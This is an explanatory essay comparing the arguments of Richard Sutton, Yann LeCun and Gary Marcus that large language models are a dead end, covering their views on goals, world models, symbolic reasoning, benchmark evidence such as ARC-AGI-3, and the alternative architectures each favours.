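# The arguments of Sutton, LeCun and Marcus that large language models are a dead end

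## What does each of the three say is wrong with large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents that now write much of the world's code. Many of the people who build LLMs expect them to reach human-level intelligence with more computing power and further training. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are the best-known researchers who say this will not happen. Their objections concern different parts of how an LLM works, although people tend to cite the three together as if they shared one objection. This section therefore describes those parts first.

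During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation.

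Most current models then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the code or a second network that imitates human ratings. A pure LLM is a model with neither this second phase nor symbolic tools. After release, the weights of most models stay fixed, but the model can still learn within a conversation because it computes each token from all the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes this in-context learning as the use of new associations from the input alone, with no change to the weights.

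Each critic has a stake in the answer. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. LeCun won the same award in 2018 for his work on neural networks. He left Meta after twelve years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion for a rival approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the early 1990s for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules. (The companies they criticise have a good deal more money at stake.)

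### Sutton's argument from goals

Sutton made his case against LLMs in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is next-token prediction. Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens changes nothing in the world and the tokens arrive whatever the system does.

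Sutton argues that without a goal, no action is better than another, so nothing makes a model's reply to a user the right or wrong thing to say. He calls this a lack of ground truth. He uses this to reject the usual defence of LLMs, which is that imitating human text gives a system a good "prior", a reasonable starting belief that experience can improve. A prior is a first guess at some truth, so Sutton says there can't be one where nothing counts as the truth.

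One might think the ground truth is obvious: it is the token that really came next. Sutton's reply is that the next token is the model's action and tells it nothing about how the world will respond. Compare a chess program that learns only from records of grandmasters' games. It finds out which move a grandmaster would probably make, and its training never tells it whether the move wins. Patel pointed out that one can simply ask an LLM how a user is likely to respond, and get a sensible forecast. Sutton granted this, but said that when the user responds differently the model is not surprised in any sense that matters, because nothing in it changes. (Whether it follows that LLMs have no model of the world is a question for the next section.)

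Reinforcement learning poses a problem for this argument. Patel argued that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics. He added that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. His concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Once a grader scores outcomes, there is a right thing to do by Sutton's own definition, and what the model learned from text becomes a prior about it in the ordinary sense. So the argument from goals works against pure LLMs, but the leading companies no longer sell those.

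Sutton also makes a historical argument. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that AI methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that exploit more computing power. He told Patel that a developer could in principle start with human text and add experience later, but that in practice people get locked into the human knowledge and then lose to those who did without it. That may well happen again, but this argument generalizes from a handful of past cases and doesn't identify a fault in the models themselves.

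Sutton's point about fixed weights identifies a limitation of large language models, with or without reinforcement learning. It rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and it is most useful when fitted to the agent's own situation, such as a particular client, a group of colleagues or a worn motor. Nobody can supply that knowledge in advance, so the agent has to learn it on the spot and keep learning as things change.

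In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from 2026, the hosts objected that chatbots already store memories about their users and learn in context. Sutton replied that the chatbots' weights never change, and that new concepts were formed entirely in the weights. Javed agreed that context alters the model's state, but said a learner must also be able to revise what it has long relied on. His example was people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. He also accepted one host's exception, that the company behind the coding tool Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data pooled from its users. Javed counted this as an inefficient kind of continual learning, since no user can teach the model something for their own use only.

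Most deployed models do stop learning in the sense Sutton and Javed mean. How well context and stored notes can substitute for updating the weights is an empirical question, which Sutton and Javed argue by example.

### LeCun on data and on errors

LeCun objects to what the models are trained on. He argues that text captures little of the world, and that a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest LLM has from text. His lectures give estimates of these amounts, which have changed over time. The table compares the estimate in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) with the one in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026).

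| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes | 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes |
| Waking hours in a child's first four years | 16,000 (about 58 million seconds) | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million, at 10 bytes per second each | 2 million, at 1 byte per second each |
| Visual data | 1.1 × 10^15 bytes | 1.1 × 10^14 bytes |
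| Child compared with LLM | about 50 times as much | about 1.2 times as much |

A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the text in the right-hand column. Still, vision's fiftyfold advantage over text has shrunk to roughly a tie, partly because the models now train on more text, but mainly because LeCun cut his figure for each nerve fibre by a factor of ten, a revision already present in the slides of LeCun (2025). A comparison that depends this heavily on one rough estimate cannot show much about volume. A byte from the optic nerve also probably carries less new information than a byte of text, because each moment of vision nearly repeats the one before it.

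LeCun's remaining claim is about content. He said in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that language has little to do with it. Marcus (2020) had already described a case that complicates this claim. In *The Next Decade in AI*, while doubting that perceptual data alone would repair a language model, he pointed out that blind children develop rich internal models of their surroundings and learn a great deal of language without any visual input. Blind children do have touch, hearing and the ability to move about, so LeCun could still keep his point about interaction, but the arithmetic about the optic nerve does not support it.

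In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun says that the same kind of model can't simply be trained on video, because predicting the next word is tractable but predicting the next frame pixel by pixel is not. Most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable, and his own design starts from that problem.

He has a second, older argument, which concerns the way LLMs write. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

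P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer is error-free 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about one time in 23,000. LeCun concluded in 2024 that autoregressive LLMs were "doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix them.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that every token has the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out these assumptions and notes that dropping any one of them weakens the predicted decay, often dramatically. All of them look doubtful. Models routinely abandon a mistaken solution partway through and start again. Risk is also uneven. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens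 in natural text depend much on distant context. If only those 9% have the 1% risk of error, the 1,000-token answer is correct about 40% of the time. The decay is slower but still exponential. It stops being exponential only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues propose as a hypothesis and say they have not yet fitted to data.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can also make matters worse. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model that has made an error conditions every later token on the faulty text. The result can be a fluent continuation of a wrong start. So part of LeCun's worry stands, but the formula does not show that the models are doomed. Even if the formula holds, small gains in accuracy let a system complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*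 (2025) works this out for tasks of many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps.

PPC Land reported that LeCun was still showing the formula in September 2025, by then with the words "assuming independence of errors" added. He left it out of his slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. In those slides he says that AI can win the Mathematical Olympiad, where a single proof can run to well over a thousand tokens.

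### Marcus on rules and variables

Marcus's argument is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he made three claims about human thought, which *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates as separate hypotheses. The first is that people represent relations between variables and extend them freely to new cases. The second is that people build complex structures out of parts and can recover the parts. The third is that people distinguish an individual, such as Felix the cat, from the kind he belongs to. The dispute over neural networks has mostly been about the first claim.

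Marcus's standard example, from an experiment he published in 1998, is a network trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010 and 1010. The network learns to copy these, and it also copies even numbers that were not in its training set, such as 1110. But when it is given 1111, it returns 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is f(*x*) = *x*, where *x* can be anything. The network does not learn this rule, because each output unit learns its own set of weights and gains nothing from what the other units have learned about copying. The unit for the last digit has only ever had 0 as its target, so it outputs 0. Adding hidden layers did not help. Marcus concludes from cases like this that networks are good at interpolating among their training examples and poor at going beyond them.

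He also admits in a footnote that success depends heavily on how the problem is set up, and two papers support this. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), Mitchell and Bowers repeated the test with five-digit binary numbers, training on the sixteen even ones. An ordinary fully connected network got 12% of the odd numbers right, while a convolutional network, the design that made LeCun's name, got 100%. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) contains a proof that certain networks cannot extend an identity rule to new letters when each letter has its own input unit, but can partly succeed when the encoding spreads letters over shared units.

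Transformers, the networks inside nearly all LLMs, also reuse their weights across positions, so the 1998 result does not apply to them directly. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether its broader lesson applies. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a pattern such as ABA or ABB and asked it to complete a third. The tokens were arbitrary, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. Marcus and colleagues had used the same patterns in 1999 to show that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. Llama completed 95% of its test patterns correctly. Yang and colleagues then swapped internal activations between prompts to trace how it did so. They found that early components of the network label each token by its role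 in the pattern, middle ones predict which role comes next, and late ones look up the token that fills it.

That looks very much like an operation over variables. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found something similar in small transformers trained on algebra problems in which every symbol changed its meaning from one problem set to the next. The transformers were nearly perfect even on algebraic groups left out of their training, but they scored only about 60% on problems that required chaining facts by associativity.

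On this evidence, Marcus was half right. Symbol-like machinery seems to be what lets a network handle abstract patterns, and he said so when most of the field resisted the idea. But he also thought engineers would have to build the machinery in, and Llama developed it through training on text without anyone doing so. He can still argue that the learned version is less exact than a symbolic program. A three-line program would complete these patterns every time, while Llama, admittedly no longer a strong model, got one in twenty wrong.

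Marcus's current position depends on that gap. In October 2025 he wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* that the core weakness is "distribution shift", meaning cases unlike those in the training data. Sutton partly agrees, since he told Patel that nothing in the training method makes a network generalise well. He also said that generalisation is hard to test because the models have been trained on so much that nobody knows what is new to them.

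### How they came to be grouped together

Marcus is largely responsible for grouping the three together. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, published the day Patel's interview appeared, he wrote that he had begun criticising LLMs in 2019, that LeCun had arrived at a very similar critique by the end of 2022, and that Sutton, "the patron saint of scaling", had now joined them. He added that one could replace Sutton's name with his own without changing a word. By Marcus's account, Sutton responded by thanking him for his critiques and agreeing with them.

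The alliance between Marcus, Sutton and LeCun was surprising. In 2020 Marcus had attacked Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* for drawing its evidence from closed problems such as board games. Sutton had just told Patel that general methods like learning and search had "totally won" against systems built on human knowledge, including symbolic ones. And LeCun advises his colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning for most purposes. Marcus acknowledged some of this, writing that he and Sutton agreed about the problems and less about the solutions. Even their agreement about the problems is loose, because a network that obeyed rules perfectly but never learned after release would resolve Marcus's objection but not Sutton's.

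Sutton said in his interview with Patel that LLMs start "in the wrong place". The phrase "dead end", which is not quite his either, appears in the interview's title and a chapter heading. He also called LLMs' command of language surprising and impressive. In 2026 he went further, telling Sequoia Capital that they were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and that the fluent use of language was "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He objects that people treat this part of intelligence as the whole.

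LeCun has conceded more, without drawing attention to it. In 2024, LeCun's slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things LLMs were not good for. By 2026, he was asking why AI could write code, pass the bar exam and win the Mathematical Olympiad but not clear a dinner table. Marcus concedes the least. In December 2025, he said in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* that LLMs are useful and that they let people think about what a world with human-level AI would be like before anyone has built it.

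## Do large language models lack a model of the world?

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus all say that LLMs lack a proper world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen next, especially as a result of an action. Marcus lists the need for a world model among his points of agreement with Sutton. But each of them would test for one differently, and a system can pass one test while failing the other two.

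### Three tests and a cup

Suppose a system pushes a cup off a table. Sutton would look at whether it predicts what the push will lead to, registers surprise if something else happens, and learns from it. If it expects the cup to shatter, but the cup is plastic and bounces, it should expect the next plastic cup to bounce too. In his interview with Patel, Sutton used the term "transition model" for this knowledge of what an action will lead to. He didn't restrict it to physics, and one of his examples was Patel's knowledge of how to travel from California to Edmonton.

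LeCun would look at whether the system can use continuous, noisy input, like a camera's, to predict the effects of its actions well enough to plan. For example, it should be able to estimate roughly how hard a push would send a cup over the edge of a table and where to put a hand to catch it. It would not need to predict where every shard would land if the cup broke.

Marcus would look for a record in which the system represents the cup, the coffee and the cup's owner (call her Ann) as separate entities and explicitly updates the relations among them. After the push, the record should show that the cup is on the floor and no longer contains the coffee, but still belongs to Ann.

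A chatbot that reads a story about Ann's cup may answer every question about it correctly. It would then pass Marcus's test, at least as far as its answers can show, although it has received no camera images and its weights have not changed. A robot trained on video might satisfy LeCun by catching the cup in mid-air, but have no record of whose cup it was. A very simple reinforcement learner could pass only Sutton's test. It learns to predict a crash after each push and stops predicting one when somebody lays a carpet, but it never represents the cup as an object.

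Sutton, LeCun and Marcus also use the word "grounding" in different senses. All three mean a connection between a system's symbols and the things or events they stand for. For Sutton, the connection comes from outcomes, because reward shows whether an action was good and later experience shows whether a prediction was true. For LeCun, it comes through the senses, so "cup" has to be tied to how cups look and behave. For Marcus, "the cup" has to refer to one particular entity that the system is tracking, so that "it" two sentences later refers to the same one. A text-only chatbot could have grounding in Marcus's sense but not in the other two. A warehouse robot could correctly link the word "cup" to its camera images and still lose track of which of two identical cups it was supposed to fetch.

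### Patel's objections to Sutton

Patel opened the interview by saying that a network could hardly emulate trillions of tokens without building a world model. Sutton answered that the models imitate people, and it is the people who have the world model. He argued that an LLM can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

Patel then asked whether next-token prediction isn't literally prediction followed by an update on surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action. That fairly describes a chatbot talking to a user, but not training. During training on text, the tokens come from other people and the network can't influence them, as Sutton himself told Patel. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights more when the network had rated the next token less probable, so it does update on surprise.

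Text also describes many actions along with their consequences. To continue "She pushed the cup off the table and it", a network has to predict an event, or at least the way people describe one. So Sutton can't claim that predicting text involves no ground truth about the world. He could still object that a description is not the event itself, which matters for everything that people rarely write down.

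Patel's other objection was that models revise their views within a context. He described a model that works on a mathematics problem, realises that its approach is misconceived, and starts again. Sutton simply repeated that nothing in the model changes. Taken literally, that is false, since coding agents change course whenever a program they have run fails. What survives is a narrower point: the change is lost when the context ends, because the weights stay fixed. (Patel's example wasn't the best one for his purpose, because spotting a flaw in one's own reasoning is different from being surprised by the world. A better one would put a model in an unfamiliar environment and let it act.)

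### What researchers find inside the networks

Researchers who look for world models inside networks mostly use a weaker definition than Sutton, LeCun or Marcus. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts an LLM as having a world model if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its internal activations and those activations causally contribute to its predictions. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations.

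In the classic case, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) summarises this and later work as showing that the networks developed an internal representation of the board, which supported predictions even for positions that no real game could reach. For a while, this was the standard reply to the claim that LLMs merely imitate.

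Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put a harder question to such networks, namely whether they use what they have learned when they turn to a new task. The main experiment concerned planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that

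F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear. A comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. They trained each network further on small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the board. They then measured whether it gave the same answer for move lists that lead to the same board, and whether it gave different answers for different boards. A perfect score on each measure is 1. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did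 not improve either score. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to lump together boards that allow the same legal moves, keeping as much of the board as they need to predict the next move.

This result may not carry over to LLMs, because the orbit network was small and was trained on no text, whereas any LLM's training text includes Newton's law many times. But it does show that a network can predict very well without a correct underlying model. That is a problem for Patel's opening argument and also for Sutton, who told Patel that a world model is what would let you predict what will happen.

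*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues) is the most useful probing study of 2026 for Marcus's test, because it uses real LLMs and ordinary English. The prompts describe seven boxes and their contents, then a series of changes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and finally ask what one box contains. If the model kept a running record, a probe should be able to read the location of every object just before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the whole scene were right about the objects mentioned less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for the contents of the one box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). So the model gathers the relevant facts when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of the scene.

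Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal by tagging the object as gone, without regard to which box it was in. They predicted that if Box 0 and Box 3 each held a pill, and the pill in Box 0 was removed, the model would lose the pill in Box 3 as well. CodeLlama did so 56% of the time and the larger Llama-3.1-70B 27%. This error, in which the model tracks the kind of object but loses the individual one, is very close to what Marcus has been complaining about since 2001.

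People are not especially good at this either. Drożdż and Heilbron asked 48 people to read short stories in which characters move objects around, then say where an object ended up. When people had to supply the answer themselves, accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty, and a model with only 410 million parameters matched human accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer computes its answer from the full text. Still, gathering the facts when asked evidently works well for stories of this length.

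These are all older models, which answered without writing anything down first. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because it divides the tracking into shorter stretches. Current models write a lot before they act, and the best evidence about them comes from a set of games.

### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet and Mike Knoop's foundation, ARC Prize, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It consists of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player can press a handful of keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

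The scoring rule, which *Schema* (2026) sets out, rewards players for learning from few actions. Completing level *l* earns

*l* × min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model took. The total for a game is then divided by the sum of its level numbers, and it can't exceed the score for finishing the same levels at human speed. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. In a six-level game the easy opening level is worth 1/21 of the total, a little under 5%.

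People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch, so in most games they either failed the opening level or took several times as many actions as a person. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They named one of the three common failures "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which the model saw correctly what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game.

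Six months after launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more or less solved the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. How close it came depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November comes from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The perfect score also appears in ARC Prize's *Results*.

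| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort (September 2026) | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The ARC Prize table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still score far lower. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the games, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmark of static puzzles.

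With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing around 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level, so the comparison leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

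Astra's notes are more revealing than its scores. It devised a shorthand for each unfamiliar game and used it to record where things were, what the controls did and what to do next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, extended it to cover combat and moving patrols, and added a program that checked its predictions against what it observed.

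Marcus responded the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them. He said the key question is how robust this ability is, which nobody knows, and that he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. He labelled the whole post very tentative.

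Marcus is entitled to some satisfaction, because Astra's notes are the kind of record he has always said a mind needs. It is less clear whether they vindicate his view of how to get one, because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. If Astra learned to write such notes through training, they would show, as Llama's abstract patterns do, that symbols matter and that a network can develop its own.

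### What the harness contributes, and which tests the models pass

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a harsh conclusion from the gap between the two columns. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Neither contains any information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. A harness that only preserves a model's own reasoning gives it memory, but can't supply a rule the model never worked out. A person who forgot everything but a few notes between moves would also play badly.

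So a model with a suitable harness passes Marcus's test in small worlds with fixed rules. But the standard harness is the one that preserves the readable notes, and Astra scores lower with it. The near-perfect results also depend on hidden reasoning, and outsiders can't check whether that reasoning contains an explicit record or something more like what CodeLlama does, which is to gather facts on demand.

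The result of Sutton's test is mixed. Within a game, Astra makes predictions and changes its model when they turn out wrong, and it needs less experience to do so than most people. After the game, its weights are the same as before. Sutton would call this a failure to learn, and by his definition it is, but he can no longer say that the models make no predictions that events could contradict.

No model has passed LeCun's test, and ARC-AGI-3 has almost no bearing on it. ARC Prize made the games turn-based so that they would test reasoning and not perception. Nothing on the grid changes while the model deliberates, whereas a falling cup would keep moving. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. Progress there is fast too, but most of that benchmark is still unsolved.

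## What would each of them build instead?

Clearing a dinner table, LeCun's example of a job that AI still can't do, shows how the three designs differ. The job takes perception, physical skill and some idea of what the diners want. Sutton would have a robot learn it by doing it. LeCun would have the robot choose the best movements by predicting their results. Marcus would have it reason from explicit facts about cups, plates and people.

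### Sutton: learning from one stream of experience

Sutton would build an agent that receives sensations and rewards and acts for as long as it runs. In his interview with Patel, he divided it into four parts. The perception component turns sensations into a representation of the current state. The policy chooses an action in that state, the value function estimates how much reward is still to come, and the transition model predicts what each action will lead to. All four learn from the same stream of sensations, actions and rewards, with no separate training phase.

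Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the table is clear and nothing before that. A single reward at the end of a long job doesn't show which movements helped. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns from changes in its own estimates. After each step it computes an error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the estimated values of the states before and after the action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

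Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot's estimate is 0.5 while a cup stands on the table. It picks up the cup, gets no reward, and now estimates a value of 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. Because the error is positive, the robot raises its estimate for the earlier state (to 0.522, if it adds a tenth of the error) and becomes more likely to pick up cups. If the cup then slips and lands on the floor, a state with an estimated value of 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.71, and the robot becomes less likely to use that grip. The robot can learn to hold a cup this way without being shown how, but it will drop some cups while learning.

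Neural networks are bad at learning continuously, for two reasons. Training on something new tends to overwrite what a network already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this second problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, and in each one it had to tell apart two kinds of picture. In the 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

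Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with one addition. The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are. Every few hundred updates, it resets a unit with a very low score. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't change the network's output at first. The algorithm doesn't reset it again until it has had time to become useful. With this addition, the network kept learning new tasks without the decline.

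The picture experiment measured accuracy only on the current task, so it shows that a network can keep learning, but not that it retains what it learned earlier. Sutton described a separate cure for forgetting to Sequoia Capital. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far it moves at each update and which the network also learns. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Sutton called forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed only hope to have the two methods working well together in the next couple of years.

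That is the first part of Oak Lab's programme. The second is abstraction, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton, describes in five steps. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, such as holding a cup, and sets itself the task of bringing that feature about. It learns a way to do so, learns to predict the result, and then plans with that prediction. A robot could then plan to fetch the cup and take it to the kitchen without planning each motor movement. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab is aiming for an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed wants it to have a trillion parameters, but admits that just storing them would probably take more than 20 watts today.

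### LeCun: predicting encodings and planning with them

LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an image or a stretch of video into a set of numbers called an encoding. A predictor takes that encoding, usually together with a proposed action, and predicts the encoding of what comes next. Training compares the prediction with the encoding of what actually came next, so the system never has to generate the next image or video itself.

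Suppose the robot's camera can see a tree through the window. A model that must predict every pixel has to predict how the leaves will move, which nobody can do, and if it minimises its average error it will produce a blur. An encoder can leave out the details of the leaves and keep the information about the cup.

The encoder could leave out everything. If it gave every image the same encoding, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by computing the targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training then moves the predictions towards the targets but can't directly change the targets. A newer method, SIGReg, which LeCun developed with Randall Balestriero, pushes the encodings in each training batch to spread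 out in a bell curve in every direction, which identical encodings can't do. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes recovered nothing from a related model's encodings of a block-pushing task when SIGReg was removed.

Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. The encoder first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of patches hidden from it. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. To act, the robot needs a picture of the goal. It looks for the actions *a* that minimise

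*E*(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖

where *z* is the encoding of the current view, *P*(*a*, *z*) is the predicted encoding after the actions, and *z*_goal is the encoding of the goal picture. It tries 800 candidates, keeps those whose predicted results lie closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. Then it makes one movement, looks again and replans. Choosing a movement took 16 seconds.

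The same procedure with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many candidates, and never picked up an object and put it in the right place. The comparison is a little unfair because Cosmos was not designed for this. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *La-JEPA*. They trained the same small robot controller first on V-JEPA's features and then on the codes inside a video generator, which have to keep enough detail to redraw the picture. With the generator's codes, success on simulated tasks fell from 85.6% to 71.9% in ordinary scenes and from 33.1% to 4.7% in scenes with random changes. This is good evidence for LeCun's choice, at least for controlling robots.

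For the dinner table, the goal would be a picture of the empty table. V-JEPA 2 needed more than one picture even with a single object. Reaching for a cup at first makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that only chooses moves that increase the resemblance never starts. Assran and colleagues therefore added two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

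*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports the year's strongest JEPA planning result on a real robot, and its method removes the need for those pictures. It adds a second predictor that works over longer stretches of time and plans in macro-actions, each a code of four numbers that stands for a chunk of movement. The first encoding this predictor predicts becomes the goal for the ordinary predictor. The table shows how often each system picked up an object and put it in the right place. π0.5 is a rival system built on a model trained on images and text.

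| System | Goal given as | Cup | Box | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | three pictures | 80% | 65% | Assran and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | one picture | 0% | 0% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| V-JEPA 2 with two levels of planning | one picture | 70% | 60% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| π0.5 | written instruction | 68% | 36% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |

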